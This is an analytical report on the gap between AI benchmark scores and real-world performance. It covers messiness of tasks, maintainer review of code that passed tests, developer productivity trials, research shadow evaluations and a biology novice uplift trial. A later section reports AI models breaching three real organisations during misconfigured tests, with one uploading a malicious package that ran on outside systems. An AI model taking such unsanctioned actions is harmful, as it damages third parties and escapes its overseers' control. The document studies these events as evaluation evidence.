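Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured how tidy METR's own tasks were. They listed 16 properties that tend to make real work harder than a test, and gave each task a point for every property it had. The total is the task's messiness score. Here are six of the properties, with invented examples from an attack on a company:

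| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A weak specialist has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the task | The attacker sets off an alarm |
| Changing environment | Things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing | Staff install an update that closes the way in |
| Active opponent | Someone or something exploits the agent's weak moves | A security team studies the intruder and blocks its route |
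| No way to check | The task gives the agent no means of checking its answer | The attacker can't tell a real database from a decoy |
| Unclear causes | The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect | A server crashes during the attack, perhaps by coincidence |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to manage several processes at once or work with others | The attacker has to hit several power companies in the same hour |

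METR's tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rates by about 8 percentage points. If that pattern continued, an agent's chance of success would be about 47 percentage points lower on a task with a messiness score of 9 than on METR's average task. Nobody knows whether it continues, because METR had no tasks that messy. Messiness also explained only a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain. Kwa and colleagues chose properties that they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the scale may be less useful for predicting how newer models perform.

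Some kinds of disorder in a task trouble people more than agents. In one experiment, METR gave a set of files meaningless names and made the question about them vaguer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50% of runs. With the original question, which mentioned an "AR report", o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

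Agents also improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. Within the range METR could test, messiness seems to delay agents' success rather than prevent it.

Real work also requires background knowledge that test tasks are designed not to need. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from METR's own software and found that its maintainers fixed them 5 to 18 times faster than contractors who were new to it. Agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but agents did not complete it in any of about 30 runs. If the same ratios held for an agent with a 12-hour time horizon, that would correspond to between 40 minutes and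 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work.

That evidence is limited to a few issues and three old models, but it suggests that the right human comparison depends on the threat. A hacker who attacks an unfamiliar company knows as little about its systems as a new contractor, so METR's usual times are a fair guide. An agent meant to replace a company's research staff has to compete with people who already know those systems, so their times are the better comparison.

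Kirgis and colleagues report that small obstacles such as pop-up windows and CAPTCHAs held back web-browsing agents even as their other skills improved. They also describe customer-service agents that charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. Such errors would usually score zero on a benchmark, the same as harmless failures.

### Advantages that tests leave out

In METR's 2025 data, more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged for the same task. Someone who wanted the result badly could therefore have spent several times as much on the agent and still paid less than the expert would have charged. UK AISI has found that larger budgets help agents with hacking.

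Most tests also give the agent no human help. Suppose an agent fails eight of ten long tasks, but would have succeeded in five of those eight with a ten-minute correction from a competent person. The agent scores 20% alone, but would score 70% with that person's help. The 20% is more relevant to the risk of an agent escaping human control, while the 70% is more relevant to the risk of a skilled criminal using one.

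A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, claims that much of the real improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from better scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's tests missed it. But when METR tried both products, neither lengthened the time horizons of the models it tested. Both observations could be right, because people usually give these products instructions and check their results, and nobody does this in METR's tasks.

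### Code that passes automatic tests

Software offers the best evidence on how automatic scores compare with human judgement, because project maintainers routinely decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR scored its work with tests that the projects' developers had written, then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand.

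The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. None of the 15 solutions was good enough to add to the project without changes. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, and many had untidy code. One of the four that passed the automatic tests did not correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, while the original developers had spent 1.3 hours on a typical task.

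This study was small, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR (2026) addressed some of these problems in a larger study. It recruited four maintainers of three projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

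Maintainers often disagree about what is good enough, so METR also showed them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers' reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or failed to fix the problem. Acceptance rates also seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, but this difference shrank and became statistically insignificant when METR looked only at the best model of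 each period.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the automatic tests rejected. It checked 31 rejected solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The sample is small, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions, so the true gap may be somewhat narrower than 24 points. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models.

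The gap between automatic and human grading should be much smaller for hacking, because an attacker cares whether a program opens the database, not whether it is documented. Capturing a flag is therefore a fairly good stand-in for what a real attacker wants, although it doesn't measure whether the agent would have alerted the defenders. METR's results are a more serious warning for AI research, where other people have to understand and build on the work.

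### Developers with and without AI

A solution that needs 26 minutes of repair could still save time on a 1.3-hour task. METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves time in practice. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In one trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer), but they believed it had made them faster. The best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without help, so someone who had seen only those scores would probably have predicted that AI would save the developers a lot of time. But the trial had few participants, and developers who know a large project well may have the least to gain from an assistant that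 lacks that knowledge.

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains why METR considers the trial's results unreliable.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| New trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
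| New trial, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, notes that some refused to risk being put in the group that had to do so. Developers also held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the developer's total time, but if the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. Bowley also criticises posts that presented the 18% as METR's finding.

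METR (2026) believes that AI probably sped up these developers by late 2025, and that the effect could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the trial. METR also points out that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure. Someone who supervises three two-hour tasks at once finishes all three in two hours, but each task still takes two hours.

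Surveys avoid the refusals, but they rely on people's beliefs, which may be wrong. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect, because developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

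In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code people produced. Contributors at Anthropic were producing about 8 times as much code as before. In the simplest version of METR's model, the overall gain in a researcher's productivity is

*U* = 8^β

where β is the share of the work that coding made up before AI. If coding was a third of the work, researchers become 2 times as productive, and if it was half, 2.8 times. METR found that the estimate changes little if researchers can swap coding for other work more or less easily. But the model treats 8 times as much code as 8 times as much useful coding. If half of the additional output were worthless, the gain with β at a third would be about 1.65 instead of 2. METR's work with the maintainers gives some reason to suspect that code has become cheaper faster than good code has.

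### Research questions without a known answer

Coding is only part of research, and benchmarks of AI research mostly ask an agent to improve a number that someone else has chosen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the other parts of research with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a good unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

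They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it received before. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate budget for experiments and full access to the web.

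The people who wrote two unpublished papers rejected the agents' attempts at the same research questions, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow, and very dense writing. They were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by how well they ran hundreds of hours of experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the scaffold.

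The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents gave them up too easily. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, using tests too small to show whether they worked. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no good method existed. AI reviewers kept rejecting its drafts for many of the same reasons the authors later gave. The agent added caveats instead of starting again, and finished with 59% of its money unspent.

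A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, failed in a similar way. Given the same question, time and budget, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, much of it before testing any idea on a large scale. This makes it less likely that a poor scaffold caused the original failures.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. I doubt that bias explains the result, because the faults were specific and the AI reviewers had noticed many of them. But the study covered only two questions, and six days is far less time than the original authors took. The study also left out Anthropic's Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research.

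Before the experiment, twelve collaborators who study agents professionally gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures underestimated the agents' engineering ability. They expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

Blind review by a conference would remove the graders' bias, but its decisions are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

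The shadow evaluations are fairly strong evidence that these two models fell short of a threshold about replacing a company's whole research staff. They are weaker evidence about whether the models could speed up research, because a person could choose the question, notice the dead ends and leave the engineering to agents. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving results on well-defined measures, which agents already do well.

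### Biology tests and beginners in a laboratory

Test results and practice differ most in biology. By 2024 a model had matched or beaten humans in two categories of LAB-Bench's research questions. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Results like these helped persuade several companies in 2025 that they could not rule out their models giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

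*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together represent a method for producing viruses from genetic material.

In the randomised laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

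The trial had so few successes that its results are consistent with a wide range of effects. A standard method for comparing two proportions gives a 95% interval for the difference in success rates, from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. In relative terms, AI could have cut the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it.

The trial does rule out a large effect. If AI models of mid-2025 had enabled even a quarter of novices to finish the work, about 19 people in the AI group should have succeeded, but only 4 did. This is valuable evidence because someone who knew only that a model had outscored virologists might have expected an effect that large.

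The result does not exclude an effect that would worry a government. About 7 in 100 novices would succeed without AI, and the interval allows for 13 or 14 with it. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6. I think a modest benefit is most likely.

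The tests and the trial measure different things, so their results are compatible. The Virology Capabilities Test gives a model a well-written question with all the relevant details. A beginner may not notice which detail matters, may ask the wrong question, or may understand the answer and still handle the cells badly. An experienced biologist would have fewer of these problems, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

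Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026, so the best direct evidence about novices concerns models that are more than a year old. Later models may explain procedures better or spot mistakes in photographs of an experiment. The result is therefore not evidence that current models are safe.

### Break-ins at real organisations

In cybersecurity, some evidence of what agents do in the real world comes from accidents during testing. UK AISI's simulated networks have no people responding to an attack, so an agent's success there doesn't show whether it could break into a working organisation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests whose faulty setup let them reach real systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the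 tests dated back to April, and the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Google disclosed a case of its own in September.

These cases show that agents can succeed against defences that no evaluator has simplified, which tests on simulated networks leave in doubt. Nobody had prepared the three organisations for a test. The malicious package also relied on outsiders downloading software they trust, which a closed simulation usually can't include. The attack on Hugging Face provides similar evidence.

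Real break-ins show that agents can enter some organisations, but evaluators can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many organisations the agents tried to enter. Three successes in three attempts would be far more alarming than three in 3,000.

The victims are also a biased sample, because an agent that can choose its targets, or happens to come across many, will tend to break into the weakest. Three break-ins may therefore be little evidence that the agent could break into well-defended organisations, even if all three were easy for it.

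Incident counts are an equally poor way to compare models. One model may appear in more incidents than another because its developer ran more tests, gave it more internet access or searched the logs more carefully.

Evaluators can learn more from a real break-in by recreating it in a simulation. With the victim's agreement, they could copy the relevant part of its network, fix the number of attempts and run several models against it. This would give a success rate for that network, which a single break-in cannot. They could also add defenders and check whether the organisation's security staff would have noticed the agent before it did any damage.

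### Choosing between kinds of field evidence

No single method suits every question, and the slowest ones answer some of the most important.

| Method | Cost | Speed | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of test results | Minutes to days of an expert's time per result | Days to weeks | Whether work that passed an automatic test is really good enough | Whether the agent could do a whole project |
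| Open-world trial, in which an agent does a complete real project | Thousands of dollars per run, plus expert grading | Weeks | Whether the agent can handle the whole project, and where it fails | How often it would succeed, since there are few runs |
| Uplift study | Many participants and months of staff time | Several months to a year | Whether AI causes a certain group of people to achieve more | Small effects, rare successes and newer models |
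| Incident data | Little to collect, but someone has already suffered harm | Unpredictable | That an agent has done something under real conditions | Success rates, and dangers that haven't yet occurred |

Expert review is the cheapest way to correct a benchmark. In METR's 2025 work on its own software, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution. Different maintainers' grades had correlations of 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors, so the savings from hiring cheaper reviewers would not have been worth the less consistent grades.

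Evaluators can have experts review a random sample of the passing solutions instead of all of them. Suppose an agent passes 60% of 1,000 automatically scored tasks, and experts accept 50 solutions in a sample of 100. The agent's corrected score is then about 30%, with an interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The experts would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because the share of passing solutions that are acceptable can change.

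Open-world trials are better for finding obstacles that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. In an earlier trial, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 created and published an iPhone app, according to Kirgis and colleagues. These trials also show which parts of a project agents can already do, as the research study did for engineering. Hacking trials need the target's permission. If 20 companies agreed to let an agent attack them and it broke into 5, its success rate against similar companies could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Companies that volunteer probably have better security than most, so the rate against other companies might be higher.

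Uplift studies are the only method in the table that directly measures how much AI adds to what people can do without it, but they become very expensive when success is rare. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in the laboratory trial, roughly four times as many as took part. If they instead tested a single stage that 40% of people complete without AI, they would need only about 95 people per group to detect a rise to 60%. Trials of separate stages are therefore more practical, provided that at least some of them cover the stages that stop most novices.

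The delay is harder to fix than the cost. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February. Developers released several stronger models in between. Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a protocol and a pool of volunteers ready, so that they need only a new group of participants to test each new model. They would still have to run the groups with and without AI at the same time, since beginners in a later year may have different skills.

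A developer that must decide on a release within weeks will usually have only benchmark scores, expert review and perhaps one or two open-world trials. It can use older uplift studies to estimate how far benchmark scores exceeded practical results in the past. But that estimate is reliable only if the gap has stayed the same, and METR's two developer trials suggest that it can change a lot in less than a year.
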